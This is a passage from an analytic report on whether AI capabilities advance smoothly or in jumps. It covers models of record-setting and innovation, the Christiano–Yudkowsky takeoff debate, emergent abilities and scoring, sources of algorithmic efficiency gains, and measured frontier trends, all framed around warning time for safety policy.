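Yin and Wang explain all three regularities with a model that combines radical and incremental attempts. A solution has a very large number of parts, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall score is a weighted sum of theirs. Occasionally an innovator makes a radical attempt, drawing new random scores for every part. The rest of the time, innovators work incrementally, keeping the best solution so far and redrawing one part's score until it beats that part's previous best, then moving on to the next part. A part that nobody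 has worked on yet is easy to improve, so one success tends to bring several more. A part that hasn't improved after a hundred attempts probably has a high score already.

Suppose there have been *n* attempts so far, the last record was *Q* attempts ago, and *W* is the wait until the next one. The model gives

P(*W* ≥ *w*) ≈ 1/(*w*/*n* + 1) × 1/(*w*/*Q* + 1)

The first factor is the chance that no radical attempt succeeds. It equals *n*/(*n* + *w*), the same expression as for draws from a fixed distribution. The second factor has *Q* in place of *n*, because incremental work on the current part began only after the last record. The share of attempts that are radical cancels out, because a smaller share reduces the number of past radical attempts to beat and the number of future ones that could beat them in the same proportion.

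If a task has had 1,000 attempts and the last record was 100 attempts ago, the chance of no new record in the next 100 is 1/1.1 × 1/2, or about 45%. If the last record was only 10 attempts ago, the chance is 1/1.1 × 1/11, or about 8%. If it was 500 attempts ago, the chance is about 76%. When the number of attempts since the last record (*Q*) is much smaller than the total (*n*), the odds are roughly even that the next record will take at least *Q* more attempts.

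Even the 8% is high compared with what a constant chance per attempt would give. A task whose last record was 10 attempts ago has about even odds of another within the next 10. If the chance per attempt stayed constant at that level, the task would go 100 attempts without a record only about one time in a thousand. A forecaster who sees a burst and assumes a steady rate would therefore be far too confident that the burst will last.

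In the long run, the model's expected number of records grows as *n*/ln *n*, between the two simple cases, but individual tasks vary widely around that average. If records were independent of one another, going from a thousand attempts to a million would shrink the spread between tasks, relative to the average number of records, by a factor of about 22. In the model, the relative spread shrinks by only about 30%, because early bursts and droughts have a lasting effect on the total. Yin and Wang found a similarly large spread in the data.

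They also tested whether access to the best solution matters. In one series of programming contests, the organisers at first let everyone see all entries immediately, and later hid them for the first two days. Fully visible phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden phases of the same length. In data science contests where entrants couldn't see one another's work, the current record holder's chance of setting another record stayed nearly constant, while everyone else's fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Yin and Wang expect the same pattern among AI developers, where a company that keeps its methods secret can go on refining its best model while outsiders depend more on rare leaps.

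The results have two limits that matter a great deal for safety policy. The first is that they count attempts instead of calendar time, and research effort seldom stays constant. Suppose every attempt is a draw from a fixed distribution and the total number of attempts doubles each year. Next year's attempts will then equal all the earlier ones combined, so there is a 50% chance that one of them is the best yet. This holds every year, however long the drought has lasted, so waits measured in years are no longer heavy-tailed. *On the records* (2017) tests this idea on real series of records. Even where the waits had the shape that growing effort predicts, the growth rates needed to explain them were at most 0.8%, which suggests that growing effort was only part of the explanation. A laboratory that automates its experiments and runs a year's worth in a month would also go through bursts and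 droughts twelve times as fast.

The other limit is that Yin and Wang count records regardless of size, so an improvement of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 30. A burst of records can therefore be a smooth climb in small steps, and a drought can end in a jump in level or in a trivial gain. Whether a safety buffer is large enough depends only on the total improvement, which a count of records doesn't measure.

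### How large the discoveries are

Economists have studied the size of discoveries to explain a puzzle about growth. The number of American researchers rose greatly during the twentieth century, but American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and productivity kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, explained this with the mathematics of record-setting. In his model, researchers draw production techniques at random, and only a technique better than all earlier ones earns a patent. After *K* draws, the chance that the next one succeeds is about 1/*K*, so a constant rate of patenting requires ever more research.

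For productivity to grow by a steady percentage from a constant number of patents, the average patent must always bring the same percentage improvement. That requires ideas to follow a Pareto distribution, at least among the very best. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is *x*^(−β), so a smaller β means a heavier tail. The chance that a new record is at least twice as good as the old one is 2^(−β), however good the old one was. This is 12.5% when β is 3 and 50% when β is 1. On average, the best technique improves at the growth rate of *K*, the total number of draws, divided by β. For example, if *K* grows by 6% a year and β is 3, productivity grows by 2% a year.

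Most familiar distributions have thinner tails than this. With an exponential distribution, for instance, each record beats the last by the same average amount, so the percentage gains shrink as the records rise. If the number of draws grew only exponentially, productivity would rise linearly and its growth rate would fall towards zero.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, showed that steady growth is possible even when the distribution of idea quality has a thin tail. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly as ingredients are added. Twenty ingredients allow about a million combinations, and forty allow about a trillion. If quality is exponentially distributed, the quality of the best combination grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of combinations, and therefore in proportion to the number of ingredients.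 The best combination from forty ingredients will be about twice as good as the best from twenty. If researchers explore 2% more ingredients each year, productivity grows by 2% a year.

Jones argues that researchers would not have to test all of a trillion combinations, because they can discard most of them at a glance. He recounts a remark by the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream.

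Counting ideas helps distinguish the two models. In Kortum's, a constant number of fairly large ideas keeps growth steady, while Jones's requires a growing number of small ones. Annual US patents rose to about 390,000 in 2019, almost half of them granted to domestic inventors. Jones argues that under Kortum's model this increase should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast as before, which did not happen. Patent law changed in the meantime, so the raw count is weak evidence, but a separate measure of breakthrough patents rose more than twentyfold over the century. Jones concludes that thin tails and many small ideas fit the evidence better, which is also more reassuring for anyone worried about jumps.

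The result depends on how the quality of ideas better than any found so far is distributed, which nobody can observe. If quality follows a lognormal distribution, whose tail is only somewhat heavier than the exponential's, growth accelerates in Jones's model as the stock of combinations grows. If it follows a Gompertz distribution, which has a thinner tail, productivity rises only linearly. The models produce a long period of steady growth only if the tail has the right shape, and steady growth so far doesn't guarantee that the tail has the same shape further out.

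### When luck averages out

Both economists obtain smooth growth partly by assuming a very large number of products. Kortum is explicit about this in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an earlier version of the work. The model has infinitely many kinds of goods, so the results of research are random for each good but certain in total.

Suppose each product has a 10% chance each year of a discovery that makes it 50% better, and otherwise stays the same. A single product improves by 5% a year on average, but in nine years out of ten it doesn't improve at all. With ten independent products, there is a 35% chance that none of them improves in a given year. With 10,000 independent products of equal importance, the average improvement will almost always be between 4.7% and 5.3%. Someone who saw only the average might think that progress was steady, even though each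 product improves only in jumps of 50%.

One requirement for a smooth sum is that no single part counts for too much. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) studies this in a model of a product whose cost is the sum of the costs of its parts. In each attempt, an innovator picks a part at random, draws new costs for it and every part that depends on it, and keeps them if they lower the combined cost of those parts. In the simplest version, every part affects *d* parts, including itself, and the product's cost falls in proportion to *t*^(−1/(γ*d*)), where *t* is the number of attempts and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a part. If γ*d* is 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 20%, a common figure in real industries.

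The formula describes only the average path. In one simulation, four parts were equally slow to improve and together made up most of the cost. Random variation in their progress largely cancelled out, so the total fell smoothly. In another, one part was harder to improve than all the rest. As the other parts became cheaper, this part came to dominate the cost, which then stayed flat for long periods and fell in occasional large steps. Costs are therefore steadier than performance records only while many parts contribute substantially to the total. A technology's progress can also start out smooth and become jumpy as the easy improvements run out and one bottleneck remains.

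Averaging also fails if a few gains are much larger than the others. A total normally becomes more predictable as more gains are added, because the largest gain makes up a smaller share of it. If the gains follow a Pareto distribution with β of 2 or less, their variance is infinite and the usual rules for the size of forecasting errors no longer apply. If β is 1 or less, the average is infinite too, and a single gain can be a large part of the total no matter how many others there are.

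Shared causes are harder to notice. Suppose some discoveries help many of the 10,000 products at once, so that the yearly gains of any two products have a correlation of 0.1. That correlation would be easy to miss when comparing two products, but it would make the average fluctuate as much as the average of ten independent products, by nearly five percentage points in a typical year instead of 0.15. AI research has obvious shared causes. A better training method or a faster chip can improve a model's programming, mathematics and biology together, which is also why a single index can summarise many benchmarks fairly well. Forty benchmarks that rise together therefore give much less protection against surprise than forty independent ones would. Jones left open what happens when combinations that share ingredients have related quality, though he expected the results to hold if the relationship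 was weak enough.

Finally, averaging fails when results change the speed of research. A lucky discovery in battery design doesn't make the next chemist faster, and bad luck elsewhere can offset it. But one that makes all researchers twice as fast brings every later discovery forward. The effects of good luck then compound, and the growth rate may change permanently, which is a trend break.

### Does a slightly worse version come first?

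Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who study the risks of advanced AI, have argued for years about whether AI will become powerful gradually or abruptly. They set out the main points in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), which began with Yudkowsky's comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

Christiano's argument starts from competition. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. If a company could raise a given sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth half that sum to someone to train an AI that merely transformed the world. Christiano therefore expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He also thinks jumps are more likely on problems that have received little money,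 because large improvements are still available. He expects that by the time AI is close to transforming the economy, the industry will have spent trillions of dollars on research and used up the easy gains.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse version first but denies that it must have nearly the same effect. An AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of one with all 20. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but "they weren't prototypes that flew but 80% slower". No digital currency appeared a year before Bitcoin with most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains very similar to ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. *Takeoff Speeds* answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be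 trying to make AI useful. Similarly, AI Impacts found that product features often jumped but measures of a product's main purpose seldom did.

The models of research can't settle whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right on this point, because each model assumes one side's view. In Yin and Wang's model, a solution's score is the sum of its parts' scores, so a design with 19 good parts out of 20 equally important ones gets about 95% of the full score. This is Christiano's premise, and McNerney and colleagues' model makes a similar assumption about costs. If a design worked only when all its parts did, 19 out of 20 would score nothing. In Jones's model, the quality of each combination is an independent draw, so a recipe with 19 of the 20 ingredients doesn't help predict how good the complete one will be. That is close to Yudkowsky's view of invention, but total growth in the model is still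 smooth. Yudkowsky also expects world economic output to stay on trend until AI abruptly ends it, so a smooth economy is weak evidence against his position.

In a race among many competitors, the old record is the "slightly worse version" of the new one, and the models show how far apart the two are likely to be. If quality has an exponential tail, the average gap between the best and second-best attempts is about 13% of the best after 1,000 attempts and 7% after a million. More competition brings the runners-up closer, as Christiano would expect. If quality has a Pareto tail, the gap doesn't shrink however many competitors join. With β at 1, there is a 50% chance that the best attempt is more than twice as good as the second best. Christiano's argument therefore needs thin tails as well as competition. Jones's patent evidence suggests thin tails for the economy as a whole, but is little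 help in judging any single technology.

Their other main disagreement is about feedback. Christiano wrote that before there is an AI that is great at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny, continuous change in the cause can make an enormous difference to the result. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it.

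The comparison is sound, but how abruptly growth happens depends on the time between generations of neutrons. A quantity that grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation doubles after about 693 generations, which takes less than twelve minutes if a generation lasts a second and almost 58 years if it lasts a month. Training and testing a new AI model usually takes much longer than a second, so a factor barely above one would at first cause hardly any visible acceleration. The danger would come from a factor that kept rising, or from cycles that became much shorter.

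Feedback is also fast in Christiano's own scenario. He imagined AI first doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of them would fit into a year. Something would stop the process before then, but progress would be continuous throughout, with a slightly worse version preceding each step. A safeguard that takes eighteen months to prepare would still be late if work on it began at the first doubling.

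Yudkowsky also objects to relying on continuity because progress may look gradual only in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises. For feedback from AI into AI research, at least, the quantity to watch is fairly clear. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They recommend that the leading AI companies measure it in a standard way, since outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from indirect signs. They also warn that a company may hesitate to share these figures if its competitors don't.

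## Experiments on AI models: sudden abilities and the sources of algorithmic gains

Unlike historians of technology, AI researchers can rerun development under different conditions. They can train a family of models that differ only in size, or remove one invention from a modern design and measure how much worse the model performs. These experiments bear on two possible kinds of jump. An ability might appear suddenly as models grow, or a new training method might suddenly make every model better with the same amount of compute.

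### The case for emergent abilities

Pretraining loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers use more compute, but Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that performance on particular tasks often does not improve this way. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. Scores on such tasks stay close to random guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

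OpenAI's GPT-3 models got almost no three-digit additions or subtractions right until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models did no better than guessing when trained with 10²² FLOP or less, but did far better with 30 to 50 times that amount. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, counts 137 emergent abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper.

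Experts can misjudge why larger models fail to improve on a test. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the model's design was at fault. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored clearly above chance. A forecaster who trusted the developers' explanation would not have expected scale alone to produce this improvement.

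### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is partly right. If a task needs *L* correct steps, and a model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^*L*. For a task of 30 steps this gives:

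| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

Suppose a model must get 30 steps in a row right to complete a task. Raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% halves its errors but barely moves its score on the whole task. If each tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on each step, starting from 80% accuracy, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.1% to 4%, 19%, 43% and then 66%, even though the loss falls at the same rate throughout.

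Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted only perfect answers, accuracy on the longer sums jumped suddenly. When they counted roughly how many symbols were wrong, the same answers improved steadily with model size. They also found that all the models, even the small ones, beat chance when given enough extra questions. A shorter test can miss this, since a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance of failing every question on a 200-question test.

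Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed there appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. On tests where LaMDA seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit. The team also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggested that the work might end the worry about large models with unpredictable abilities.

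Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that even among small models scoring near chance, the larger ones assigned more probability to the correct answers. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose a category, and because the smoother measure didn't help them predict when a score would rise.

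### Why the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters

Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people often care about the harsh score. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and an answer of 37 isn't much better than a wild guess. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares an emergent ability to clearing a hurdle. An athlete's jump gets higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply.

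The same holds for many kinds of harm. An attack on a computer network may need dozens of steps, and an attacker who fails at the last one may get nothing. A regulator would then care about the chance of completing the whole attack, so the 30-step table describes the danger better than the underlying smooth curve.

Measuring the smooth curve could still give warning. Someone who knows that a task has 30 steps and that accuracy on each is rising towards 95% can anticipate the danger. Barak doubts that this will often be possible, because we may not know how to break a complex task into predictable parts before anything has solved it. Small errors in forecasting each step also become large errors for the whole task. A forecaster who expects 95% accuracy on each step predicts 21% success, but if the real figure is 97%, success is 40%.

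The all-or-nothing score can also hide danger. Suppose a model gets each step right 80% of the time, and its user can tell when a step has failed and ask it to try once more. If the two attempts are independent, accuracy per step rises to 96%, and the chance of completing all 30 steps rises from 0.1% to 29%. A developer who tested the model alone would have recorded almost no ability, even though a competent user could already complete the task with it nearly a third of the time. It therefore makes sense for safety tests to record both the all-or-nothing score and the accuracy per step.

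### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

The scoring critique doesn't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same text and with the same basic design. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. On 12 tests in English and Chinese, models with the same pretraining loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

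On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two general exams and a set of mathematical word problems in two languages), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to rise. Du and colleagues rescored the exams using the probability the model gave to the right answer, which should remove any effect of all-or-nothing scoring. The new scores still stayed flat until the loss fell to about the same level. Results using the Brier score were less clear because it also improved before that point, though Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement doesn't always mean a model has got better at the task.

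Scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so this was closer to a trend break than to a level jump. A developer who tested often enough would have seen the climb begin, but could not have predicted when it would begin from the flat scores beforehand. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to Du and colleagues' mix of training text and their tokenizer. Pretraining loss may be a good proxy for an ability once researchers have seen the loss at which it starts, but they can't use it to predict where an ability that no model has yet shown will start.

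Compute is a weaker proxy for the same purpose. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters and less training compute. They attribute this to Meta's use of more text and better filtering. Wei and colleagues had warned that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

### Attempts to predict when an ability will appear

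Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to find the starting point using only models that still failed. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples make it appear in weaker ones still. If *E* is the pretraining loss at which the score begins to rise and *D* is the number of examples, the relationship is

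*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

where *k*, α and *C* are constants that they estimated from the data. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that a user might include in a prompt, which gave a prediction for models without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues estimated the curve from saved copies of a three-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with seven and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four tests. They then discarded the stronger copies to see how early they could have made the prediction. Models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear were enough for MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, but tests of grammar and common sense required about half.

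Those margins are short in calendar time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the best of the four predictions, made when compute still had to grow 4.3-fold, gives about eleven months of warning. The worst, made when it had to grow 1.9-fold, gives about five. If better algorithms also make each unit of compute three times as useful every year, the warnings shrink to about six and a half months and less than three. The safeguards in the earlier example had a lead time of nine months, which is longer than all of these warnings except the first.

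Performance is much easier to predict once a model shows some success. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted performance of this kind from models with a thousandth of the compute, which would give over four years of warning at the same rate of growth. This is a good reason to design tests that weak models can partly pass.

They also tried a harder case, a set of programming problems of which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model of that size to test the prediction. In all their experiments, they also assumed that the larger model would have much the same design and training as the smaller ones. To use the method for a dangerous skill, a forecaster would have to know which skill to test and have suitable examples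 of it.

### Chance and early signs inside small models

Research since then has found that luck affects which models gain an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random values from which training started. The results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average, even on a continuous measure of error. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden, random gains during training in language models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten runs of each size. The gains came when a model learned which earlier words to look at for the task. Larger models were more likely to succeed, but at a given size one run might solve a task reliably while another failed completely.

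The average over many runs can therefore rise smoothly, like the average of the 10,000 products in the earlier example, even though each run either gains the ability or doesn't. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so the average is of limited use to them. Suppose models of a certain size have a 30% chance of gaining a dangerous ability. A developer who tests one and finds nothing still faces a 30% chance that the next model of that size will have it. Nobody has shown that randomness matters this much in frontier models, which would cost too much to train ten times.

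Some abilities are preceded by warning signs inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Before a small transformer can do this, it develops an internal part that looks back at the previous word. Howe trained 30 models with identical settings and found that when this part formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained induction (rank correlation 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match). The warning typically came about 15% of a training run before the ability.

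The same sign can also appear when the ability never follows. Howe built an artificial language in which looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, then prevented the models from learning induction. The simple rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs, while a stricter rule based on more of the mechanism raised none. Before applying this to a dangerous skill in a large model, researchers would have to work out which internal changes precede that skill.

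*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a model produced, changed abruptly at the same point in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, recommends checking whether a newly claimed jump still appears with a different score, a different subset of questions and a different prompt, and whether anyone can trace it to a mechanism.

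Official assessments remain cautious about whether sudden jumps can be predicted. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted some progress in predicting emergent abilities. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They said it was too early to know whether the new prediction methods would change this, and that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

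Models became sharply better at adding large numbers when users asked them to work step by step. This improvement came from a better way of using the models and didn't require larger ones. Wei and colleagues found that such prompting helps only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, about 10²³ FLOP in one family. A safety test can therefore be accurate when it is run but out of date a month later, even if no one trains a new model.

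### Where gains in training efficiency come from

A better training method can also move a model past a threshold. Researchers measure the gain by how much compute the method saves, so a method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute is a tenfold gain. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024, from hundreds of published language models, that the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 gave a combined gain of about 22,000 times. That total could come from one large invention or from hundreds of small ones.

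Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to break down algorithmic gains with an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace one component at a time. They started from a small modern transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and put back older versions of its parts, including the methods for adjusting the model during training and for representing word order. For each change, they measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

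Most of the changes produced a gain of less than a factor of two, and several made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them all, including the gain from switching to transformers from the older LSTM design (which reads text one piece at a time), would give 21.7 times, but the actual combined gain was 7.9 times. Even after Gundlach and colleagues added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total stayed under 100 times, far short of 22,000.

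Much of the difference turned out to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the transformers' advantage grew with compute. It was about eightfold at a high loss, which small models can reach, and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the curves to the compute that developers were using in 2023 gives the following breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Size of gain at 2023 compute | Share on a logarithmic scale |
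|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other improvements in the calculation | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row comes from a correction to an earlier rule. In 2020, Kaplan and others advised developers with more compute to use relatively little of it for extra data. Hoffmann and others showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of data should grow together. The mistake mattered little for small models and more for large ones.

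The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, a long tail of small innovations or errors in their own curves could account for the rest. Even if small innovations explained the whole gap, the two large ones would account for about 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The evidence therefore suggests that a few large innovations produced most of the gain, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress is less smooth than the usual exponential trends imply.

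A large innovation need not cause an equally large jump in what models can do. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, with that year's compute, a modern version would have been about 77 times as efficient as an LSTM. They also cite compute growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models, so a 77-fold gain equals about three years of that growth. The real step was smaller because the original transformer lacked some later refinements. The rest of the gain arrived gradually as compute budgets grew. A three-year jump is too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but it would use up a safety buffer designed for twelve months.

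Gains that depend on scale also make the rate of progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same extra technique, worth a factor of two. The series becomes 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs of the same compute, but it doesn't improve after the first factor of two compared with ordinary transformers. A forecaster who extends the first trend could predict years of algorithmic progress even if nobody invents anything. Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may be the effect of steadily rising budgets, and it could slow if budgets stopped growing.

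### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in May 2024, shows what progress looks like between large innovations. Entrants try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time. The data stays the same, and anyone can build on the previous record.

The public list of records starts at 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The twelfth record, set in November 2024, was about five minutes. No single record cut the time by much more than a third, so the ninefold speedup came from many modest improvements. These included Muon, a new method for adjusting the model during training, and a faster way of handling attention, the operation a transformer uses to look back at earlier text.

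The records came at very uneven intervals. After the second, in June 2024, there were no more until October, and then ten came in less than seven weeks. This pattern resembles the bursts and droughts that Yin and Wang found in other contests.

The records follow a more regular curve when plotted by number instead of by date. A statistical test for changes in the trend places the clearest break at the twelfth record. Before it, each doubling of the number of records cut the time by about 43%, and afterwards by about 31%. Such a curve would help an entrant guess how much the next twenty records will reduce the time, but not when they will be set.

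The speedrun is consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' findings. Its entrants started with a transformer, so the largest innovation was already in the baseline, and they all worked at one size, so their results can't show whether a gain grows with scale. The contest also measures training time on a particular machine. Some records came from using the chips better, which shortens training without reducing the number of calculations. Developers benefit from both kinds of saving, but a rule based on training compute would reflect only a reduction in calculations.

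### From small experiments to frontier training

Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer had 29 million parameters. They fitted their curves to training runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards and extended them to the 2023 level of about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than a million times the lower figure. Bengio and colleagues report that the largest runs have since probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

Over such distances, a small error in the slope can change the result greatly. Suppose a new design's advantage is estimated to grow 32-fold when compute grows a millionfold. If the true exponent is 25% larger than the estimate, the advantage grows 75-fold, and if it is 25% smaller, only 13-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers by 25% in either direction, the two large innovations still made up most of the gain, so that conclusion is more reliable than the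 figure of 352.

They also warn that researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and have published very little about large LSTMs. LSTMs trained with equal care might have done better, which would shrink the largest item in the table. Their study stops in 2023 and doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether more recent progress also came from a few large steps.

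Kaplan and colleagues' rule shows how small experiments can mislead even experts. Later researchers traced the rule's error partly to the small size of the models it was based on. By then, developers may have used the rule to train much larger models.

Small tests could also miss a jump altogether. Suppose a new method makes training 20% less efficient than the old one in a small experiment, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. After five such increases, it would be about 26 times as efficient, but most researchers would have dropped it after the first test. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such algorithms, though they haven't identified one. If one exists, a company with a very large budget is the most likely to find it. Outside researchers who can afford only small models may be unable to see the gain, even if the company publishes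 the method.

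## Measured trends at the AI frontier

Only the leading companies can retrain a frontier model with one part removed, as Gundlach and colleagues did with small transformers. Outsiders have to judge whether the pace of progress has changed using a few dozen published scores, usually one per model on each measure. Three times since 2024, at least one of the usual measures has departed from its earlier trend line. Researchers still disagree about whether each change was a level jump, a trend break or a fault in the measure.

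### Reasoning models in 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress sped up around then on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and two indexes that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine learning code.

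Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. A third could bend once, at whatever point best fit the data. The other five steepened with time, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A line that can bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one. As a commenter points out in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, an analyst could use the extra freedom just to hit the last point. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by their predictions, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting models from the next six months. It then added one more model, refitted and predicted again, and repeated this until the data ran out.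 A curve that bends to reach one unusually good model does badly on this test, because later models don't follow it.

On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, combining a level jump with a trend break, as superconductors did in 1987. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, for example by counting only numbered releases from three large companies.

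The test relies on hindsight, which more data won't remove. Epoch AI chose its curves in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had mattered. The pair of lines predicts well, but a forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to draw it. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the rate of growth. These curves barely differ from a straight line at the new slope over six months, but they can differ enormously over three years.

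WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could also have missed an acceleration. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Tasks in these fields are therefore well suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and developers reinforce whatever succeeded. Skills that are harder to check may not have improved at the same accelerated pace.

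*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's updated figures, reports that METR's old estimate had the time horizon doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. Among models from 2024 onwards, it doubled roughly every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year. At that pace, a safety buffer based on the old estimate lasts half as long as planned.

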